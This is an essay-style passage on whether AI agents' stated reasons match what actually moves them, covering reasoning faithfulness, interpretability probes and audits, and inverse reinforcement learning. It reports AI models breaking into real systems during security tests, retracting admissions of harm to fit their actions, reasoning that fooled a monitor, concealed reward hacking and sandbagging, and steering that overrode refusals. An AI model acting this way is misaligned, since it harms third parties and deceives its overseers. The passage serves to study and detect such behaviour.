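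They are right that an omission isn't a falsehood. If the disk agent writes that it kept the folder because losing the files would be permanent, that may be true even though it doesn't mention the log. But an operator normally reads one explanation, not 16, and may never learn that the log was what mattered.

The disk agent reads about backups in a tool's output, which seems to make omissions more likely. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, placing the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's output. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

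All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when they had a summary. Most of the models also took a separate reading test, and this second gap remained when Gema and colleagues compared material that the models had rated as about equally clear, so trouble understanding the raw material doesn't fully explain it.

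An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools in seven models but widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about what they had read in the user's message. So an operator can't rely on such an instruction to fix the problem. Models may, however, treat a fact about a backup differently from a user's politics.

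*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts reasons into a model's own reasoning. One passage told the model to leave Einstein out of an answer because it hated humans, and another gave the milder justification that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The paper reports that such passages changed the outputs, but the models did not acknowledge their influence. This is a stricter test than an ordinary hint, because the reason the model fails to give is already written in its reasoning.

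One response is to stop looking for the reasons that moved a system. Babic and colleagues (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that explanations produced after the fact need motivating reasons but can't supply them, whereas a justification needs only normative reasons. They conclude that people can trust a model they can justify, even if they can't explain it. This works well for decisions that someone can check. If the folder has no backup and the files matter, keeping it was right, whatever moved the agent. But an operator who leaves the agent running overnight has to predict decisions that nobody will review, and those may depend on whether the agent responds to the existence of a backup or just to the word "backup".

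### Living up to a stated reason

A stated reason can become accurate after the event if whoever gave it then acts in line with it, as people often do. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters warns that because listeners are usually right to expect this of people, they may also expect it of AI explanation systems, which don't regulate themselves this way. An operator who reads "I kept it because there was no backup" will assume that the system will also keep the next folder that has no backup.

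We can test whether an agent regulates itself in this way. The operator asks the agent for its reason in a randomly chosen half of the runs, then gives it a new unprotected folder in every run. If the agent spares the new folder more often after stating its reason, stating the reason has influenced it. If the rates are the same, the statement may still correctly describe what the agent was going to do anyway, but the agent isn't holding itself to it.

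This kind of test reveals more when the system is under pressure. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a way to tell whether a system is committed to a norm without first identifying its beliefs. Commitment differs from compliance, since someone can break a norm and still be committed to it if they accept criticism and try to do better. The test is to change the system's constraints, such as its memory or the time it has, and see whether it adapts its strategy to do as well as the new constraints allow. Fleig-Goldstein argues that this ability is necessary and sufficient for commitment.

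An operator could break the disk agent's copying tool or halve its working memory. If the agent is committed to protecting files, it should find another way to copy them, or work on fewer folders at once. An agent that only conforms might keep calling the broken tool and then delete the folder as if the copy had succeeded.

The test can also sometimes be used to compare how committed two agents are. Suppose one vegan eats meat when very hungry with nothing else available, and also to be polite, while another gives in only when starving on a desert island. The second is more committed, because everything that would break the second vegan's commitment would also break the first's, but not the reverse. Many pairs can't be ranked this way. If one disk agent gives in to an impatient operator and another to a nearly full disk, Fleig-Goldstein would not call either more committed.

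Giving in can also mean the norm has an exception. Two people might both eat meat on the island, one believing it wrong and the other believing the rule doesn't cover starvation. More willpower would change only what the first person does. Suppose the disk agent deletes an unprotected folder to keep a hospital's booking system running. The operator can repeat the emergency but give the agent more time to think. If it now finds a way to save both, lack of time was the problem. If it deletes the folder again without looking for an alternative, its norm probably makes an exception for emergencies.

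This test is better suited to goals that take effort than to simple refusals. A read-only disk never deletes anything, however great the pressure, but it isn't committed to preserving files. Fleig-Goldstein can exclude the disk, because he counts steady performance only if the system has to change what it is doing to keep performing. Yet he also credits people with an absolute commitment if no amount of money or torture would make them harm a child, and such people may not have to change anything to refuse. The test also applies to bad ends, so the saboteur's agent could be strongly committed to destroying files.

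### Anthropic's assessment of its cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July the company had suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, which is what the models often wrote. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said.

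The company then used something close to the variation procedure. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, edited the evidence it saw, and measured how often it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real website. It acted against the target in about 69% of unedited reruns, and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. When they added a banner saying access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

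So permission changed this model's behaviour, while further evidence that the company was real did not. Yet Opus 4.7 raised the question of whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. A consideration can make a large difference when someone supplies it, even if the model rarely looks for it. The same would be true of the disk agent if it always responded correctly when told that a backup was missing but never checked whether one existed.

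Claude Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to interpret. When it was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of reruns, and stronger evidence that the target was real raised this to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, much as before. If it had continued because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have stopped it more often. But when one line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, it never continued by its original route, although it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

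Mythos 5 may have needed near certainty before stopping, or it may have used remaining doubt as an excuse to continue. Anthropic's evidence favours the second reading, at least in part. When separate copies of the model saw the same tool outputs one at a time, they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its steps. It could evidently read the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

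The reruns also show that a single good decision proves little. An internal research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company, apparently because the company was real. When researchers replayed up to ten steps from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays, and in none when they replaced the name with a fictitious one. The fact that the company was real seems to have been a consideration for the model, but a weak one, and the model may have stopped the first time by luck.

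Mythos 5 often failed to live up to what it said. When it admitted that it might be causing real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. It mostly changed its statements to fit its conduct, the opposite of what Peters describes in people. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it immediately in 90% of reruns when that was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. By Fleig-Goldstein's standard, that is at best a weak commitment to staying within the rules.

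The method has limits. When a rerun starts halfway through an attack, the model may continue partly because the attack is already under way, and edited evidence can look artificial. Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents, in which its models took severely harmful actions only after writing that some or all of what they faced was fake. Because the incidents were in fact simulated, those tests can't distinguish an excuse from a correct observation. Anthropic was also judging its own models, although it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access for a separate investigation.

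Anthropic still trusts a model's written reasoning and answers to questions more than reruns, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The July mistake makes that ranking hard to accept when the question is what moved a model. The reasoning also misled one of the company's monitoring systems, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning.

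## Testing from inside: representations, steering and audits

Models' written reasoning often omits factors that influenced their output. An investigator with access to the network can instead examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. To support the claim that the disk agent spared the folder because it had no backup, the investigator has to show that some pattern of activations represents the missing backup, that this pattern helps to cause the refusal, and that it does so through something that works as a goal. This could be a state that ranks outcomes in which the files survive above outcomes in which they don't. Without the last requirement, even a smoke detector would pass the test, because its sensor represents smoke and causes the alarm.

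### Reading, editing and tracing a network

A probe is a small, separate program trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of a probe for truth. Researchers give a language model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to label the sentences true or false. The probe receives only the activations, so if it labels new sentences correctly, those activations must carry information about truth, or about something that usually goes with it.

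A probe could help explain the agent's behaviour in the invented trials in which the operator reworded the log. The agent understood "These files exist only on this disk" when someone asked about it, but refused to delete the folder in only 47% of runs. If a probe detects a representation of the missing backup while the agent is working, the agent is registering the fact but giving it little weight. If the probe detects that representation only when someone asks, the agent probably isn't registering the fact during the job.

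Researchers change a network's activations and watch the output to find out whether the network uses the information a probe can read. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another, for example from a run in which a backup exists into one in which it doesn't. In steering, they add a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations to strengthen or weaken whatever the vector represents.

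Circuit tracing maps the steps between a network's input and output. Researchers replace parts of the network with simpler components trained to give nearly the same results, then work out how the features in this replacement affect one another. A good map of the disk agent might run from the log entry, through features for "no copy" and "permanent loss", to the refusal. But the map would describe the replacement, so its value would depend on how closely the replacement matched the original.

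### The maze network

The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun also trained networks to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right-hand corner. When it was elsewhere, one network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes diverged. Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, while always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time. The choice therefore depended partly on the layout, including how near the cheese was.

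A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze. The researchers found that eleven of these channels tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in those eleven with activations from other mazes. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the network towards the matching part of the maze.

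This control was only partial. Moving the cheese itself steered the network better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. Mini and colleagues also made a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

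Mini and colleagues describe their findings as goal representations, but most of their evidence is about the network's information on where the cheese is. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from view. Changing an agent's information can change its behaviour without changing its goal, as when someone goes to the wrong shelf because a colleague has swapped the labels but still wants the same book. Similarly, if patching made the disk agent act as though a backup existed, that would show that it uses information about backups. To find a goal, an investigator needs an edit that changes what the agent does with this information without changing the information itself.

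### A direction for preference

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, come closer to finding such an edit. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, fiction and harmful requests. They used these choices to score each task, then trained a probe to predict the scores from activations. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

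A probe could predict the scores fairly well just by recognising topics, so the researchers built a second probe that used only another program's encoding of the text, and it predicted the scores less well. They then had Gemma play an evil character. With Gemma's usual character, the original probe scored harmful tasks 4.5 points below harmless ones on average, but with the evil character it scored them 1.2 points above. The second probe scored harmful tasks lower with both characters. The original probe therefore seems to track how the model currently evaluates a task as well as what the task is.

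Steering supports this interpretation. The researchers added the probe's vector to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other. Gemma then chose the boosted task about 99% of the time, and about 1% when they reversed the signs. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Steering with the probe's vector could also override Gemma's refusals of harmful requests.

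An investigator could look for something similar in the disk agent, such as a direction on which keeping the folder scores higher than deleting it, and check that the gap shrinks when a backup exists. They could then lower the score for keeping the folder. If the agent deleted the folder while still correctly reporting that no backup existed, the edit would have changed how the agent valued the outcome but not what it knew, which would be good evidence of something that works as a goal.

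The method may not transfer easily. Gilg and colleagues couldn't steer Qwen in this way. They also found several independent directions that tracked the same preferences, so they don't claim that their preference vector is the only one. A probe they trained on Qwen's usual character was almost useless on a version retrained as a sadist. An operator who developed a probe on the disk agent therefore couldn't count on it to work on the saboteur's agent.

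Some states that influence choices may not be goals. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations. They then had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players, by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Such vectors also affected how often the model resorted to blackmail. But a bad mood can explain why someone turns down a job without being their reason for turning it down. If a "nervous" vector caused the disk agent's refusal, the investigator would still have to ask whether the missing backup activated it, and what the agent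 was trying to protect.

### Searching for hidden objectives

In a 2025 audit, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover an objective that a model had learned to conceal. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is assigned) and then trained it not to reveal this. Three of four teams found the objective without being told it. In another audit that year, investigators who could only send prompts and read replies could not identify the models that were deliberately underperforming.

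Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* to compare auditing tools, because a contest between four teams can't show which tools made the difference. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write the openings of many varied texts for the target to continue. This tool needed no access to the target's activations.

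On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or edited activations raised the average success rate to 46.9%, from 40.2% with chat alone. On models with the more robust training against confession, these tools did slightly worse than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator, a fairly small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it, so a better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

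The disk agent's caution differs from these behaviours because nobody implanted it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody implanted. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would return. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. They collected many such experiments and asked AI predictors which edits would change a model's behaviour. Three activation-reading tools that had worked in earlier audits did not improve the predictions.

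Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an implanted quirk shows up as something out of place, such as a concept absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already. The tools generally described both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. In the disk case, such a tool might report "backup" and "refusal", which the operator could have learned from the log and the agent's reply.

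The researchers let the predictors read activations but not edit them, because editing would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. Their finding therefore doesn't count against patching or steering. It does suggest that reading activations adds little when an operator can change the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, describes getting clear gains from such tools as an open challenge.

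### Neurons that "speak for" a proposition

Levin Hornischer and Hannes Leitgeb's method in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* uses the language of reasons directly. They start with a set of possible situations, such as 1,024 images of handwritten digits with their correct labels. A neuron's "reasons vector" is the list of its activations across all of these situations. To calculate how strongly the neuron speaks for a proposition *A*, they treat high activation in a situation as support for that situation's being the actual one, update the probabilities accordingly, and compare the odds of *A* before and after:

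> strength = ½ log (odds of *A* after ÷ odds of *A* before)

Suppose there are four equally likely situations, two with a backup of the folder and two without. A neuron has an activation of 1 when there is no backup and −1 when there is a backup. The update multiplies each situation's probability by *e* raised to the neuron's activation, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The odds that there is no backup go from 1 to *e*<sup>2</sup>, so the neuron supports "there is no backup" with a strength of 1. If its activation were the same in all four situations, the strength would be 0.

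Hornischer and Leitgeb checked their results by intervening on the networks. In a network that reads digits, they altered the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against a digit. For nine of the ten digits, this always made the network stop giving the correct answer. They also altered ten positions in the last layer of a small language model that classified film reviews. This turned correct "positive" classifications into "negative" ones in 97.9% of cases, and the reverse change worked in 98.6%.

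They specify that they mean epistemic reasons, which are reasons to believe something. A neuron that supports "there is no backup" is evidence that there is no backup, much as the log entry is. It would be equally good evidence if it had no effect on the rest of the network, because the calculation uses only the neuron's activations. The interventions show that some of these neurons do affect the output, but that output is a classification, such as "this review is positive", and a motivating reason has to favour doing something.

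An investigator could instead calculate how strongly each neuron's activity is evidence for the proposition "the agent will refuse". That would help with prediction, but the fact that the agent will refuse isn't its reason for refusing. The method could locate the information the disk agent acts on, but the investigator would still have to show how that information bears on anything the agent is trying to achieve.

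### How internal tests mislead

Information that is easy to read from a model's activations can be hard to connect to its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on a grid. Their probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, which placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. About 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if that map had been accurate, which suggests that the model was pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map.

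Yet when Arghal and colleagues patched activations at a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had read the map, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, and only at certain other points in the text. The map the probes read may have been a by-product, or the model may have stored the same information in many places. Likewise, a probe might detect the missing backup in the disk agent's activations only because the agent has just read the log.

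Interventions can also create the behaviour they seem to reveal. *AuditBench* steered models towards honesty to get them to confess. Many confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Similarly, a strong enough push towards caution might make any agent refuse to delete anything, so the result wouldn't explain why this agent refused. It is more informative to weaken a state that is already active, and then check that, without steering, it rises and falls with the presence of a real backup.

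A researcher's label for a direction may not match what the direction represents. Friedman and Duede point out that probes of a network trained on the board game Othello gave very different results depending on whether researchers described the pieces as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". They also suggest that a probe for truth might instead detect what experts widely believe. A probe for missing backups might likewise detect the log entry, or folders that look important. Using logs that are sometimes wrong would separate these possibilities, as it does in tests from outside.

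### Whether interpretability needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede use such problems to argue that research on a model's inner states must be grounded in its behaviour across many different contexts. They criticise a common method in which researchers find a candidate state, compare it with a list of what beliefs or desires typically do, and conclude that the model has a belief or desire if the state matches. They think this comparison is too coarse to rule out rival explanations.

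For example, the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled when deciding how to act. Both states guide behaviour, so a probe could easily fail to distinguish them. But belief should depend on evidence, while acceptance can also depend on what is at stake. The disk agent might act as if no backup existed only because a mistake could destroy valuable files. The operator could keep the evidence the same, vary the value of the files, and ask each time for a routine report on which folders have copies. If the agent reports a missing backup only when the files are valuable, it probably accepts that the backup is missing but doesn't believe it.

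Friedman and Duede argue that researchers have to know what a system does before they can work out what its parts contribute. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. The preference vector supports their case, because researchers trained the probe on thousands of the model's choices.

The opposing argument is that systems can behave identically for different reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. As long as the cheese was always in the corner, a network that sought cheese and one that sought the corner would have behaved much the same. Friedman and Duede can fairly answer that moving the cheese is itself a behavioural test. But someone has to think of moving it, and some situations are hard to stage, such as one where a deceptive agent believes nobody is monitoring it.

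Internal evidence can suggest which situations to test. One of the *AuditBench* models was sceptical of AI regulation, and using chat alone, the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs. With a tool that lists the concepts active in the network, it succeeded in 8, because concepts to do with AI governance led it to ask about policy. But with the best prompting tools, it succeeded in 15. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool for reading activations had suggested an explanation, and found that another model could have guessed each explanation from a description of the behaviour. Behaviour alone doesn't always reveal a system's reasons, but when it doesn't, the internal tools of 2026 don't often reveal them either.

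### When outside and inside tests disagree

Suppose the disk agent passes every behavioural test, but a probe finds no sign that it represents the backup as missing. The operator should normally trust the behaviour within the range of situations tested. Mini and colleagues failed to find all the ways in which a fairly small network tracked a piece of cheese, so a failed search in a much larger network is weak evidence that the representation is absent. The search would matter more if it found a different mechanism that explained the refusals, such as a list of protected folder names.

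If the probe detects the missing backup perfectly but creating a backup makes no difference to what the agent does, the behaviour should again count for more than the probe result. The agent has the information, but the missing backup isn't affecting what it does, unless another consideration would have been enough on its own to produce the same behaviour. Successful steering wouldn't change this, because it would show only that the agent *could* act on such a state.

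The case is harder when the agent behaves well but the internal state that stops the deletion seems to respond to signs of a monitor rather than to the backup. An investigator can test this in a situation where the two explanations predict different actions, such as an unprotected folder on a disposable machine with no sign of monitoring. If the agent still spares the folder while that state is inactive, the internal explanation was wrong or incomplete. If it deletes the folder, the earlier good behaviour was misleading.

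Sometimes nobody can stage that situation convincingly, because the agent may detect the test. The internal finding is then a warning on both the behavioural and the architectural account, so the operator can make every deletion reversible without first choosing between them.

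## Inferring values from choices: what behaviour leaves undetermined

An agent that wants to help its operator has to infer the operator's values from behaviour, much as the operator has to infer the agent's. For example, it has to work out whether the operator treasures an old folder or has forgotten about it. Inverse reinforcement learning is a formal method for making such inferences.

### How inverse reinforcement learning works

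Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to a policy, and the inverse method goes from a policy to a reward function.

1. *Describe the environment.* The observer lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each new state. Here the states are the contents of the operator's disk, and the actions include keeping, copying and deleting a folder.
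2. *Estimate the policy.* The observer records how often the operator takes each action in each state.
3. *Assume a planner.* The observer needs a rule for how a person with a given reward function would behave.
4. *Solve for the reward.* The observer looks for a reward function from which the assumed planner would produce the recorded policy.
5. *Use the result in new situations.* A copy of the operator's habits may be useless on a new disk, but a reward function can still rank the outcomes there.

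Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three planners that most algorithms assume. The simplest is optimality, on which people always take the best available action. Maximal causal entropy adds a bonus for keeping one's choices varied. Boltzmann rationality says that people usually choose the better option, and do so more reliably when it is much better. For two options, it comes to this:

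> log-odds of choosing *a* over *b* = β × (value of *a* − value of *b*)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a very high β the person almost never picks the worse one.

Some engineers use the method only to get a machine to imitate an expert, for example in moving a robotic arm. They don't need the inferred reward to match what the expert wants, as long as the arm moves well. The disk agent does need it to match, because it has to decide about folders the operator has never mentioned.

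### Many pairs, one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much depends on the third step. They treat a policy as the result of applying a planner to a reward function, and suppose the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so watching the person for longer would add nothing. Even then, any reward function is compatible with the policy, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy.

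Suppose the operator can keep an old folder (*a*) or delete it (*b*), and always keeps it. At least three explanations fit:

- The operator prefers *a*, and chooses the option with the higher reward.
- The operator prefers *b*, and chooses the option with the lower reward.
- The operator has no preference, and keeps folders out of habit.

The second explanation is absurd as psychology, but it predicts every choice correctly. Which explanation is true matters to an agent that wants to help. It should keep the folder if the first is true and delete it if the second is. If the third is true, it can do whatever is convenient.

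The same problem arises when behaviour is less regular. Suppose the operator keeps old folders 88% of the time. The odds are 0.88 to 0.12, or about 7.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2. By the Boltzmann rule, β times the difference in value is about 2, but the data don't determine either number separately.

| β | Value of keeping minus value of deleting | Predicted rate of keeping | What the operator would be like |
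|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | Cares a fair amount, and makes some mistakes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 88% | Cares only a little, but chooses carefully |
| −1 | −2 | 88% | Wants the folders gone, and usually does the opposite |

The first two rows differ in how strongly the operator feels, and the last differs from both in what the operator wants. A planner that ignores rewards and keeps folders 88% of the time would also fit the observed choices.

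### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every pair that fits can be used to generate the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. The habit explanation consists of the policy and a short instruction to ignore rewards, so it is about as simple as any fitting pair can be. The reversed explanation only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner, so it is hardly longer than the one it reverses.

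Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a realistic pair is more complex than these. It must specify which of a person's choices are mistakes, and how bad they are. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would need to include such details.

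Choosing the simplest explanation might lead us to the right mechanism without telling us which part of it represents what the person wants. The shortest program for everything a person would do plausibly has to contain something like goals and biases, since a list of responses to every possible situation would be enormously long. But we can still treat that whole program as the planner and set the reward to zero, as the habit explanation does.

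The results also depend on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann concede. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest description, but they would need to know the correct pair first.

### When more evidence does help

Observers can infer values much better if they know the planner. Suppose an operator can delete an old folder at once, which is worth 5, or first sort through it and then save a tidy archive. The operator discounts the later step by a factor of 0.9, and β is 1. Two very different sets of values predict the same behaviour.

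| | Reward for sorting | Reward for saving the archive | Value of sorting first, discount 0.9 | Value of sorting first, discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the archive | −2 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Enjoys old files | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, sorting first scores 7 and deletion scores 5 on either set of values, so both operators sort first 88% of the time. If they were less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5, the operator who wants the archive would usually delete the folder, while the one who enjoys old files would go on sorting. We could also tell them apart by breaking the archive program, because only the operator who enjoys old files would still have a reason to sort.

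*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that a single policy from a noisily rational planner leaves one number undetermined for each state. That number is how much the person values being in the state, given everything that may follow. For example, three states with two actions each have six unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only three independent action frequencies.

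They prove that two policies can be enough to find the reward function, up to a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect anyone's choices. The policies must come from people with the same rewards but different discount rates, or from sufficiently different environments, and the available actions must have varied enough effects. My three-step example is too small to meet that last condition, but the second discount rate still rules out one of the two explanations in the table.

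These results assume that we know the planner and its level of noise. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a similar problem, in which several experts act optimally for one shared reward. An observer of real people would have to establish that they shared a reward before learning what it was. New environments would not rule out the reversed explanation either, because an operator who always minimised the opposite of the true reward would make exactly the same choices as one who maximised the true reward, on any disk and with any discount rate.

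### Errors in the assumed planner

Real observers will get the planner at least slightly wrong, and how much this matters depends on the error. Skalse and Abate prove that if the value of β is wrong, the inferred reward still ranks every possible policy in the right order, as long as the true and assumed values are both positive. Mistaking β = 4 for β = 1 would therefore exaggerate the strength of the operator's preferences without changing their order. The theorem doesn't cover β = −1, which reverses the order.

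It also requires β to be the same for every choice. If the operator checks photographs carefully but clicks through invoices without looking, an observer who assumes a single β will conclude that the operator cares less about invoices. The optimality planner is even more fragile because it tolerates no error.

Errors about discounting can be much worse. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (both rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite ways). Almost any two reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about what the person's actions lead to, no standard planner can guarantee an error below 0.5.

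The archive example shows where this result comes from. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.89. A reward of −272 for sorting and 310 for saving the archive also makes sorting first worth 7 at the assumed rate, since −272 + 0.9 × 310 = 7. At the true rate, sorting first is worth 3.9, less than the 5 for deletion. An error of 0.01 reverses the preference here only because the two large rewards almost cancel out.

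Few people find tidying a folder that dreadful or an archive that wonderful, so an observer could reasonably exclude such rewards in advance. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case, and that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the negative results. But the restriction must come from something other than the observed choices, and it must not exclude the true reward.

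Better planners should also help. People tend to be sensitive to risk, and their discounting doesn't follow the constant rate that most algorithms assume. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments in which a wrong planner led to large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate one reduced them. They also cite an attempt to learn the planner from data, which ran into serious practical difficulties. The theorems show that a good fit to someone's behaviour doesn't guarantee that the inferred values are correct, but they don't show that the method usually fails.

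### If values consist of dispositions

On the behavioural account, two planner-reward pairs that agree about every possible situation are two ways of writing down the same dispositions, and don't mark a hidden difference in the operator. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post, describes a parallel case in physics. If a rival to general relativity made the same predictions, no data could support one over the other, and we could use either.

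An agent that has to act on the operator's values can't ignore the difference between the two pairs, because it should keep the folder under one and delete it under the other. But a behaviourist can reasonably answer that, by Stalnaker's definition of desire, an operator who reliably keeps folders wants to keep them, and the reversed pair is just a perverse notation for that desire.

Mistakes are harder for the behaviourist to account for. Suppose the operator deletes a folder in a temper, knowing what is in it, and spends the next morning trying to recover it. Both actions express the operator's dispositions, and a list of dispositions doesn't show which one better reflects what the operator values. The behaviourist could sensibly give more weight to what people do when calm, but that adds an assumption about which dispositions count.

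Even if dispositions settle someone's values, observers see only a few of those dispositions in action. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had the chance to show it by running away from one. Similarly, the operator may never have lost an important file. A behaviourist can say that the operator would be upset to lose one, but the agent can't learn this from a record of what the operator has done.

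### Using rationality to choose

The interpretive account offers a way to go beyond the record of choices. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we already know that he hates anchovies, the second explanation makes better sense of him.

De Font-Reaulx argues that we can infer values from other values in the same way. In his view, an outcome's value to a person is its value in itself plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they value. Suppose a folder is worth 100 to the operator, and a backup would reduce the chance of losing it from 5% to 1%. The backup is then worth 4 to the operator, even if the operator has never made one. Someone who knows why the backup is valuable can also predict that the operator won't want a backup of worthless files.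 An observer who saw only that the operator makes backups, and concluded that the operator values them in themselves, would wrongly predict that the operator wants one.

This is a convincing account of how people predict one another's wishes in new situations, but less convincing as a complete solution, because the calculation needs some basic values to start from and assumes that the person is fairly rational.

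We can't identify those basic values just by choosing the interpretation that makes people most rational. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs gives the operator a reward of 1 for whatever the operator in fact does and 0 for anything else. This pair makes the operator perfectly rational, but it implies that the operator never deletes a folder by accident. An interpreter must also expect people to have a fairly small number of intelligible aims, such as keeping their work and saving time.

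Armstrong and Mindermann call such expectations "normative assumptions", and infer that people must share some of them, since people often agree in their judgements about each other. But researchers have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people sometimes change their minds about which choice in a puzzle is rational. An interpretive theorist can accept that there is sometimes no fact about which of two equally good interpretations is right. That seems tolerable when the question is whether the operator kept a folder out of sentiment or caution, and accepting it doesn't make the reversed explanation any more credible.

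Armstrong and Mindermann also compare their result to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is only partly apt, because what the operator wants is a question about the operator's mind, and whether anyone should provide it is a separate question. Gabriel (2020) addresses the second question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. A developer who trains a machine on people's choices still has to decide whose choices to include, and whether the machine should copy choices that were wrong.

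### Looking inside for the answer

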